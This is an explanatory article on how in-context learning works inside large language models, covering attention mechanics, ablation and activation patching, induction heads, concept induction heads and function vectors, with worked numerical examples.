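# How In-Context Learning Works in Large Language Models: Mechanisms and Evidence

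## What in-context learning is and how its mechanism is studied

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its output. The prompt then gives a query, a new input whose output the model has to supply. The prompt below has four demonstrations and a query.

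```
The bread was stale and the staff ignored us -> bar
We laughed all evening and stayed for dessert -> foo
My parcel came a week late and broken -> bar
The view from the cabin was worth the climb -> foo
Nobody answered the phone for an hour ->
```

The expected continuation is "bar". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used prompts in this format. They report 60 to 80% accuracy with two demonstrations per class and 96% with six.

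Nothing in a model's training text ties "foo" to pleasant events or "bar" to unpleasant ones, and swapping the labels in the prompt can rule out even a faint association left over from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. When every "foo" becomes "bar" and the reverse, with the sentences unchanged, the right answer to the same query changes from "bar" to "foo". The weights are identical in the two runs, so a fixed link from sentence to label would produce the same answer both times and be wrong once. Gao and Gao made this swap in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They measured the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label minus the same figure for the wrong one. The margin is expressed in nats, and a margin of 2 nats means that the right label is about seven times as probable. The swap moved the margin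 by 7.18 nats on average and reversed its sign. The model learns the difference between a bad evening and a good one in pretraining, but it has to match that difference to two arbitrary words while it processes the prompt.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, together with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. At the time, models were usually adapted to a new task by fine-tuning, which changes their weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, as many as GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens could hold. This is the few-shot setting, while the one-shot setting allows a single demonstration and the zero-shot setting only an instruction. In a footnote, they deliberately left open whether the model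 learns a task from its demonstrations or recognises one that it met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners tend to use the term more narrowly, for cases where the model appears to learn something new.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-3 and Qwen3-4B are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. This vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total.

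The MLP works on each position separately, and only attention heads move information between positions. So if the final arrow of the foo/bar prompt holds information about the earlier sentences and labels, attention heads must have moved it there, possibly in several stages.

A head working at position $i$ multiplies the residual stream there by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector $q$. (The name is an unlucky coincidence: every position has a query vector, and only the last line of the prompt is "the query".) At each position $j$ up to and including $i$, it forms a key vector $k_j$ with a matrix $W_K$ and a value vector $v_j$ with a matrix $W_V$. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, gives each position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

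$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The head then adds $W_O\sum_j a_j v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is a learned matrix. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 over three positions give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes. Because the weights must add up to one, the head still attends to some positions even when no key matches the query well.

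After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one number per token in its vocabulary, the logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, the margin splits into a sum too:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w\cdot e + \sum_i w\cdot a_i + \sum_l w\cdot m_l\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the token's initial vector, $a_i$ is now the output of head $i$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. The vector $w$ is the direction that separates the correct label from the other one, and $\rho$ is the overall size of the final residual stream. Gao and Gao checked the identity on their prompts and recovered the model's margin with a mean error below 0.05 nats.

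### Two quantities under one name

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a handful of demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% for GPT-3 with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. The few-shot demonstrations thus added about seven points to the accuracy GPT-3 had without any.

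The other quantity can be measured without tasks. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and in ordinary text the loss falls as the context grows. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, and called the difference the in-context learning score. Early in training, their models' loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. After a short window of training, it was about 0.4 nats lower, which is roughly the difference between giving the correct token a probability of 10% (a loss of 2.3 nats) and 15% (1.9 nats). Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, renamed the score token-loss difference, to distinguish it from accuracy,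 and reversed its sign so that higher means better.

Token-loss difference and the gain from demonstrations measure different things, though on average they may well go together. Token-loss difference captures anything that makes late text easier to predict than early text, even when no task is involved. In one passage Olsson and colleagues examined, the tokens that improved most included the end of a surname that had already appeared several times. The measure is also relative, so a model that improves equally at the 50th and the 500th token scores no higher. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the difference stayed near 0.4 nats across many sizes, while Brown and colleagues found that the gain from demonstrations often grew with size. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two quantities depend on different attention heads.

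Accuracy can also mislead, because the gap between two models can change with the number of demonstrations. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports both loss over growing context and few-shot accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly beat an ordinary baseline at every number of demonstrations, but the baseline had almost caught up at eight.

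### Recognising a task and learning one

The demonstrations in a TriviaQA prompt hardly ever contain the answer to the next question, so they must help in some way other than by supplying facts. Presumably they show the model what sort of answer should follow a question.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the two possibilities task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it learned in pretraining, then applies that earlier learning. This can work even if the labels in the demonstrations are wrong. In task learning, the model learns a mapping from inputs to labels that pretraining did not contain.

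*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a prompt that is close to a pure case of recognition: it pairs Germany with Berlin, then gives Japan. A model that has stored the capitals only needs to work out that the answer should be a capital. The experiment tested whether the token "Berlin" calls up the token "capital" inside the model. For a dataset of film-review sentiment, the corresponding token, "sentiment", did not come up very clearly, so recognition is not always this easy to detect. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured the two abilities during pretraining and found that they compete, which is some reason to think they are in fact distinct.

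The foo/bar prompt requires task learning because no stored mapping fits it, but it still relies on categories learned in pretraining. Gao and Gao tried classes such as whether a word has an odd or even number of some feature, or what its third letter is, and no number of demonstrations made the models use them. The mapping was new in every case, but for these classes the models also lacked a ready representation of the class.

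### Ablation and patching

Splitting the margin into contributions identifies the components that last wrote the answer into the residual stream, but it doesn't show where those components got their information. To find that out, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output.

Ablating a head means removing its contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts. If a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text, and later layers depend on that vector, zeroing the head will damage the foo/bar answer even though the head carried no information about foo or bar. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt, which is why Yin and Steinhardt preferred it,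 though their findings also held under zero ablation.

When a head's output is replaced with an average, the result depends on which prompts the average is taken over. Gao and Gao tested a candidate circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. They kept its 67 heads running at the query and replaced the output of every other head there. With averages taken over ordinary text, the margin on prompts with rare-word labels fell from +1.13 to −0.79 nats. This was not evidence against the circuit, because keeping a random set of the same size gave −0.83 and keeping no heads gave −0.82. The replacement had pushed the model so far from its normal state that the test could no longer distinguish one set of heads from another. Averaging over matched prompts fixed this. They also report that an early version mistakenly took the replacement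 outputs from the next prompt in the file. That prompt had the same sentences and mapping with a different pair of made-up labels, so the supposedly removed heads were still contributing evidence about the answer. Correcting this moved one result from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 below it.

Any damage to a network may hurt its output, so an ablation needs a comparison with random heads. Gao and Gao chose twenty heads on one set of prompts and ablated them together on a fresh set. The margin fell by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95), while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by +0.02. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on those twenty heads in particular, but it doesn't show what they compute. A null result is only limited evidence that a component is unimportant, because other components can compensate for its loss. Ablating any one of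 the twenty heads alone lowered the margin by no more than 0.09 nats. Head types are also correlated, so the effect of ablating heads picked for one property may be due to another. Yin and Steinhardt addressed this by leaving out of each ablated set the heads that scored highest on the rival property.

Activation patching uses two prompts. Researchers write a twin of the foo/bar prompt that is identical token for token, except that the query describes something pleasant. They run the twin and record a component's output, such as one head's output at the final arrow, then run the original with the recorded output in place of the head's own. If the margin moves toward the twin's, that output carries part of the difference between the prompts. In Qwen3-4B, changing the query's class shifted the margin by 1.33 nats. Patching two heads reproduced 0.53 nats of that shift, about 40%, while patching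 random pairs reproduced less than 0.05 nats. As a further check, Gao and Gao made a twin by swapping a demonstration's sentence for another of the same class and length. No patch from that twin moved the margin by more than 0.06 nats, so the patches transmit the class rather than the wording.

Patching cannot test the role of anything the two prompts have in common, since there the replacement equals the original. It can also succeed trivially. For the pair of prompts with "foo" and "bar" exchanged, patching the keys and values at all the label tokens in every layer reproduces the full 7.18-nat effect exactly. This result is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that label tokens store the task. All other positions hold the same tokens in both prompts, so they enter the first layer in the same state. With the other prompt's keys and values at the labels, they leave that layer exactly as in the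 other prompt, and the same happens in every later layer. Gao and Gao give this argument themselves and point out that it applies equally to a transformer with random weights. Only narrower patches are informative, such as patching the values without the keys, or a few layers at a time.

### What is computed, and by which parts

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to fit into a single framework, partly because the proposed explanations answer different questions.

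Most proposed explanations of in-context learning attribute it to specific model components. Olsson and colleagues proposed that most in-context learning comes from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Another proposal is that a few heads produce a function vector, a compact encoding of the demonstrated task that can make the model perform it when added to a prompt with no demonstrations. Gao and Gao describe a memory in which each label token stores the class of the sentence before it, and the query retrieves the labels whose class matches its own. For prompts that follow an abstract rule, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines a circuit in which some heads turn tokens into variables, others continue the pattern over those variables, and a third group converts the result back into a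 token.

Two further proposals describe the function the model computes, regardless of which parts compute it. The first is that processing the demonstrations amounts to gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, on a temporary model inside the activations. The second is that it amounts to Bayesian inference. Under the second proposal, the demonstrations are evidence about which task from pretraining is the current one, and the prediction weights each task by its probability given that evidence.

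An account of the components and an account of the function can both be true, and a small calculation shows how. Write $y_j=+1$ for a demonstration labelled "foo" and $-1$ for "bar", let $x_j$ be a vector representing its sentence, and let $x$ represent the query. Now fit a linear predictor $w\cdot x$ to the demonstrations, starting from $w=0$ and taking one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2$. The step gives $w=\eta\sum_j y_j x_j$, so the prediction for the query is

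$$w\cdot x=\eta\sum_j y_j\,(x_j\cdot x)$$

This is a vote among the labels, each weighted by how similar its sentence is to the query. An attention head computes the same vote if its keys are the sentences, its values are the labels, its query vector is the query sentence, and it uses raw dot products as weights instead of a softmax. "The head looks up the labels of similar sentences" and "the model takes a gradient step" then describe the same calculation. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this sort in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. They show that, for squared error, linear prediction and fixed features, adapting a model's parameters to a context and routing inputs according to the context are both equivalent to kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts from similarity to known examples.

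So Gao and Gao's report that they found a lookup, and no step resembling a gradient update, doesn't by itself refute the claim that the model's outputs match those of some learning algorithm. Much of the support for the gradient-descent account comes from small transformers trained on artificial problems such as linear regression, where the right answer is known exactly, whereas Gao and Gao's circuit comes from pretrained models that label sentences. An output that the proposed algorithm could not give would count against a functional account. The single gradient step above is a plain sum over demonstrations, so their order cannot affect it. In Qwen3-4B, reordering the demonstrations did not change the average margin, but it changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. For those prompts at least, one gradient step of this simple form cannot be the whole computation.

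## Induction heads: copying what followed an earlier match

At the end of the sequence A B C D A, an induction head attends to B, the token that followed the first A, and makes the model more likely to predict B next. The head doesn't rely on a stored list of token pairs, so it also works on pairs that never occurred together in the training text. Olsson and colleagues based their hypothesis about in-context learning on this operation. In very small models, researchers can trace the operation down to the weights.

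### The circuit, step by step

The basic circuit consists of two heads in different layers. The head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it, whatever the tokens are. It copies the previous token's identity into a part of the residual stream that the current token's identity doesn't occupy. After this layer, B's position encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

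The induction head itself is in the second layer. Its query vector at the final A comes from that position's own token, while its keys come from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to. The query "A" therefore matches the key at B. Suppose that a match gives a score of 4, after the division by $\sqrt d$, and a mismatch gives 0:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
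| Token | start | A | B | C | D | A |
| Copied in by the previous-token head | start | start | A | B | C | D |
| Score against the query "A" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.916 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Since $e^4\approx 54.6$, B's attention weight is $54.6/(54.6+5)\approx 0.916$. Each position's value encodes its own token, so the head's output is mostly "B". If an attention weight of 1 adds 5 to a token's logit, B's logit rises by 4.6, A's by 0.17, and C's and D's by 0.08 each. If the vocabulary contains only these four letters and all start equally likely, B's probability rises from 25% to 97%.

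The start marker at position 0 prevents a false match. Without it, the first A could attend only to itself, and the previous-token head would record it as an A that follows an A.

Redwood Research tested this picture in two-layer models without MLPs, as Adam Scherlis describes in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The team replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating that head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Also matching on the last two tokens, so that A B leads to C, raised this to about 75%. These exact-match rules therefore don't account for about a quarter of the induction head's contribution, even in a two-layer model.

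A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit in which the earlier head works at the final A instead of at B. It attends to the first A and copies that token's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a key depends only on its token and position, because no earlier head has added information from other tokens. In the sequence A B C D A, copying what followed the earlier A gives B, while in C B A D A it gives D. But B, D and the final A are in the same positions in both sequences, so a head's attention score from the final A to B is the same in both, as is its score to D. If the head attends to B more than to D in the first sequence, it wrongly does so in the second too.

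In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a version of the task in which the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current one. They proved that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can solve this task only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to the sequence length $n$, whatever encoding it uses.

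The proof uses a game with two players. Alice has a list of $k$ bits and Bob has a number $i$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the $i$-th bit. No message shorter than $k$ bits can guarantee that he succeeds. To turn this game into an induction task, the proof interleaves Alice's bits with markers that Bob chooses, so that only the marker just before bit $i$ matches the final token of the sequence. A transformer that solves the task outputs bit $i$ at the end. In a single layer, each head's output is a ratio of sums, and Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens contribute separate terms to those sums. Alice can therefore send Bob her share of the sums, which takes on the order of $hmp$ bits, and Bob can finish the calculation. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, Bob could always name the correct bit from a message shorter than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

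With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length are enough, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, notes a similar one-layer limit for recognising correctly nested brackets.

The theorem describes how size must grow, so it doesn't settle what a particular one-layer model can do. Olsson and colleagues' small models have 12 heads per layer and vectors of length 768. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, compared with a window of 8,192 tokens, so the bound probably doesn't rule out a one-layer solution. Their one-layer models nevertheless failed to form induction heads. Presumably the unwieldy one-layer solutions are hard to learn, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were difficult to train on the task.

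### How to score a head

Identifying the circuit from the weights is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must show prefix matching, which means it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It must also show copying, which means its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

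To measure the prefix-matching score, also known as the induction score, researchers generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times after a start marker, and averaged the attention that a head pays from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. They used random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head might attend to a plausible next word without having matched anything. The head in the worked example would score about 0.92 at the final A. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and compares how much the head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises the others.

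### The case for induction heads as the main mechanism

The hypothesis that most in-context learning comes from induction heads covers much more than copying, because it includes heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. To support it, Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments and measured token-loss difference at many points in the training of 34 transformers, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

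The first evidence was that the token-loss difference jumps and prefix-matching scores rise sharply in the same window of training. This window runs from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. The training loss also improves faster for a short stretch there, which leaves a visible bump, the only place where the curve doesn't flatten steadily. One-layer models show none of these changes.

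The models' mistakes changed too. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows the first two instances of "Mrs". After the window, the model was worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appeared. A head that copies whatever followed a word earlier would cause this error. This is only one passage, but the error is stronger evidence than an improvement would be, because many mechanisms could make a model better but few would produce this particular error.

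Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that the model may be learning for the first time to use one layer's output in another layer, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. For the large models, they also had only 14 or 15 snapshots across training, so the coincidence in time is weaker evidence there.

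To get beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. Each head $h$ received a trainable number $\alpha^h$, and its key at position $j$ became a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. B's key now contains some of A's key without help from a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is sufficient for the jump in small models. The evidence is much weaker for large models, which may have additional mechanisms.

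The ablations are the best evidence in the paper. For each head, Olsson and colleagues ran the model once and recorded every attention pattern. They then ran it again with that head's output set to zero and all heads fixed to their recorded patterns. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablating most of the other heads increased the difference, which can happen because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. The method misses the contribution that previous-token heads make by changing where induction heads attend, because the frozen patterns preserve that effect even when a previous-token head is ablated.

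In small models with MLPs, the ablations are harder to interpret because removing a head can disrupt a later MLP, or the MLP can compensate for the loss. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size.

The rest of the argument extends the claim to large models by example and analogy. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. When a sentence is given in English, French and German, one of these heads attends to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85 but its copying score is only 0.20, probably because later layers still have to turn its output into a word of the right language. Another head works on lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", in which the number encodes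 whether the line pairs a colour or a month with a fruit or an animal. About 65% of its attention from the colons goes to the right places, compared with about 25% on the correct category if attention were spread evenly over the earlier labels.

Copying heads might generalise like this because the circuit is in effect a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts the same outcome. If the queries and keys contain abstract features instead of token identities, the same circuit matches on those features. The final argument is that the training curves look alike from the smallest multi-layer models to the largest, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same.

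Examples from a few heads on a few texts can show that induction heads are able to do more than copy, but not how much of in-context learning they account for. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but as medium and correlational for large models. The alternative they found most compelling is that large models may contain many other kinds of heads that build on earlier layers. If these form in the same window of training, they could together contribute more than induction heads do. Plain copying also improves the token-loss difference, so evidence about few-shot accuracy has to come from ablations on few-shot tasks.

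### Copying whole words and concepts

In looser copying, such as translation, a head that moves one token at a time cannot line up words with different numbers of tokens. For example, "potatoes" may be two tokens, while the French "pommes de terre" is four. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once, which they call concept induction heads.

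Feucht and colleagues tested whether a head copies whole words by measuring its effect on a word's second token. For example, "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt has some random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". They recorded a head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", and patched it into a prompt whose first half consisted of different tokens. They then measured how much more probable "ax" became after the "w". A head that copies only the next token would copy "w", which the prompt already contains. If "ax" becomes more probable, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find ordinary token-copying heads, they repeated the procedure with random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the very next token.

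Across all heads in four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, the token and concept scores did not correlate, and the top heads on one list were mostly absent from the other. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Meta's Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Earlier research suggests that a model stores the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, so a head would have to attend there to copy the word whole.

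Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list containing their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or the same words again. They mean-ablated the top heads of each kind. In Llama-2-7b, ablating token heads destroyed the copying of random tokens but left translation intact. Ablating concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can do it. General damage to the model could not produce both results, so together they are more convincing than a single drop in accuracy. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but in Pythia-6.9b the effect of ablating token heads was less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, as expected if token heads can help with those.

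After Feucht and colleagues ablated its 32 strongest token heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. For example, it changed "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a list comprehension. They chose 32 because ablating that many heads causes paraphrasing without completely breaking copying, so these examples illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

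Concept heads seem to copy a word's meaning independently of its language. In one experiment, Llama-2-7b received one prompt to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and another to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Patching the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the second made the model write "child" in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but not the word. In this task, concept heads therefore supply the meaning, and other heads determine the output language.

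These results complicate the original definition. Olsson and colleagues' translation head passed the random-token test, and Feucht and colleagues found some heads that attend to both the next token and the end of the next word. But if most concept heads score low on random tokens, ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores leaves most concept heads intact. A small effect from such an ablation would be evidence against a role for token copying, but much weaker evidence against a role for induction in the broader sense.

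### Matching on a longer context

A single token is often too little to match on. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a head that matches only "San" splits its attention between "Antonio" and "Francisco". In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences in which this problem arises constantly. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders, then joined eight copies of each ordering in shuffled sequence, for 256 tokens in all. A three-token version might use the orderings *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*. The token *c* leads to *a* in the second ordering and to *b* in the third, so predicting the next token requires identifying the current ordering. A harder version adds another level by putting the orderings themselves in several fixed arrangements.

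Three pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from context. Saanum and colleagues identified the models' induction heads using repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, and set all their outputs to zero. Accuracy fell to chance in the two smaller models, and dropped severely but stayed above chance in the largest. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had a small or negligible effect.

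This experiment provides causal evidence from pretrained models with MLPs, of which the 2022 paper had little. However, the task favours induction heads, because the tokens are random, so knowledge from pretraining does not help, and every correct answer has already appeared in the prompt. The new finding is that induction heads remain necessary when matching the current token alone would give the wrong answer.

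The induction heads in early layers matched on the current token alone and spread their attention over all the tokens that had followed it earlier. As the sequence went on, some heads in later layers came to attend more to the following tokens from the right ordering. The same contrast appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B on 32 natural-language prompts. One prompt links San Antonio to the Alamo and San Francisco to its bridge, then ends with a speaker who has seen the Alamo and really liked "San". A late head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended about equally to both cities.

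A chain of previous-token heads could explain how the late heads do this. One head copies A into B's position. A head in a later layer then copies the contents of B's position, including A, into C's. After several layers, each position holds a stretch of the preceding text, and an induction head can match on the whole stretch. Saanum and colleagues found heads whose output can be used to tell, with over 90% accuracy, whether the current ordering is the same as the one before. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of these heads attends exactly one token back. When they ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token earlier, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right ordering. The ablated head must therefore have been passing on more than the previous token's identity. They report evidence of the same circuit in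 four other models, from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

### Answers that are not in the prompt

The main objection to induction heads as a general account of in-context learning is that many few-shot tasks have answers that don't appear in the prompt. If a prompt pairs Germany with Berlin and then gives Japan, literal copying leads to "Berlin" instead of "Tokyo". Concept heads don't solve this, because the prompt doesn't contain the concept of Tokyo either. Translation is easier in this respect because the prompt contains the answer's meaning, and the model only has to express it in another language. For antonyms, a concept head can supply the word "hot", but another mechanism has to turn it into "cold".

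A literal induction head has no basis for choosing between the two labels in the foo/bar prompt from the previous section. At the final arrow it matches all four earlier arrows. Two of these come before "foo" and two before "bar", so with equal scores each label receives half the attention, both logits rise by the same amount, and the margin between them doesn't change. Such a head could explain why the model answers with one of the two labels rather than an ordinary word, which is part of what the demonstrations achieve. To pick the correct label, a head would have to match on the class of the sentence, as in the circuit that Gao and Gao describe.

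Olsson and colleagues would answer the objection with their looser rule, in which the earlier pair only needs to resemble the current one. For the Japan prompt, a head would have to match Japan to Germany because both are countries, then copy from "Berlin" only the feature of being a capital. Later layers would combine that feature with Japan to get Tokyo. Some models may well work this way, but under the looser rule "induction" covers almost any process that finds a similar example and uses what came after it, and the explanation depends mostly on the features and the later layers. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer their more abstract heads, and Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own circuit can infer abstract relations from a few examples. A full explanation of the Japan prompt would have to identify the component that carries the relation between country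 and capital from the demonstrations to the query.

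## Function vectors: a compact representation of the demonstrated task

Two groups independently extracted vectors that can make a model apply a relation, such as the one between country and capital, even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a function vector by summing the outputs of a few attention heads. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the entire residual stream at one position and called the result a task vector.

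### Summing the outputs of a few heads

Many heads respond to the format of a few-shot prompt, so Todd and colleagues needed a way to isolate the heads that carry the task itself. They used prompts with shuffled labels. For antonyms, such a prompt might pair "hot" with "night" and "day" with "down", which keeps the format and the vocabulary but leaves no rule to infer. The procedure has five steps:

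1. For each task $t$, collect few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. Record the output of every head at the last token and average it over the prompts. Call the average for head $h$ $\bar a_h^t$.
2. Run the model on a prompt with shuffled labels and note the probability of the correct answer. Run it again with $\bar a_h^t$ in place of the head's own output, and note how much the probability rises.
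3. Average this rise over many shuffled prompts and over all tasks, which gives each head a single score.
4. Keep the heads with the highest scores. This set, $\mathcal A$, is the same for every task.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task in question:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal A}\bar a_h^t$$

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers kept 10 of 448 heads, and in Llama 2 70B they kept 100 of 5,120. They scored heads by restoring one at a time, so they may have missed heads that only work in combination. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Because the vector is an average over prompts with different queries, it shouldn't contain the answer to the new query.

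At the last token, the top heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations. Induction heads would do the same, but some of the top heads don't show this pattern on repeated tokens. Yin and Steinhardt later compared how much function vector heads and induction heads matter.

### A vector for antonyms

Todd and colleagues first tried a cruder method: they averaged GPT-J's whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average at layer 12 to prompts that contained only a new word. GPT-J gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. The function vector worked better, presumably because it contains only the selected heads' outputs. The table gives average accuracy on antonyms and five other tasks: capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating into French, and forming past tenses and plurals.

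| Model | Shuffled labels | With the vector | No demonstrations | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 57.5% is roughly the share of GPT-J's few-shot ability that the vector restores. That share varies a lot between tasks. In one breakdown for prompts without demonstrations, it was 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for past tenses.

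The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J continued with the antonym of x only 0.3% of the time, but adding the vector raised this to 67.7%. With the vector, it gave the antonym 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for".

The function vector seems to trigger a computation that later layers carry out on the query. For antonyms, it can't simply be the difference between a word and its opposite, as in the familiar arithmetic on word embeddings. If adding $v$ turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then $v$ would have to equal both cold − hot and hot − cold, which is possible only if $v=0$. A vector that raised the answer's logit directly should also work in late layers, but accuracy drops sharply there.

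A function vector could also work just by making the right kind of word more likely. To test this, Todd and colleagues converted function vectors into probabilities over the vocabulary. The vector for capitals gave high probabilities to Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, while the one for antonyms gave them to words like "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". They then constructed new vectors that gave nearly the same probabilities for the top 100 tokens. With the new vectors, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals. Making city names more likely may therefore explain a good part of the effect for capitals, since the country is already in the prompt, but a similar shift in word probabilities explains very little of the effect for antonyms.

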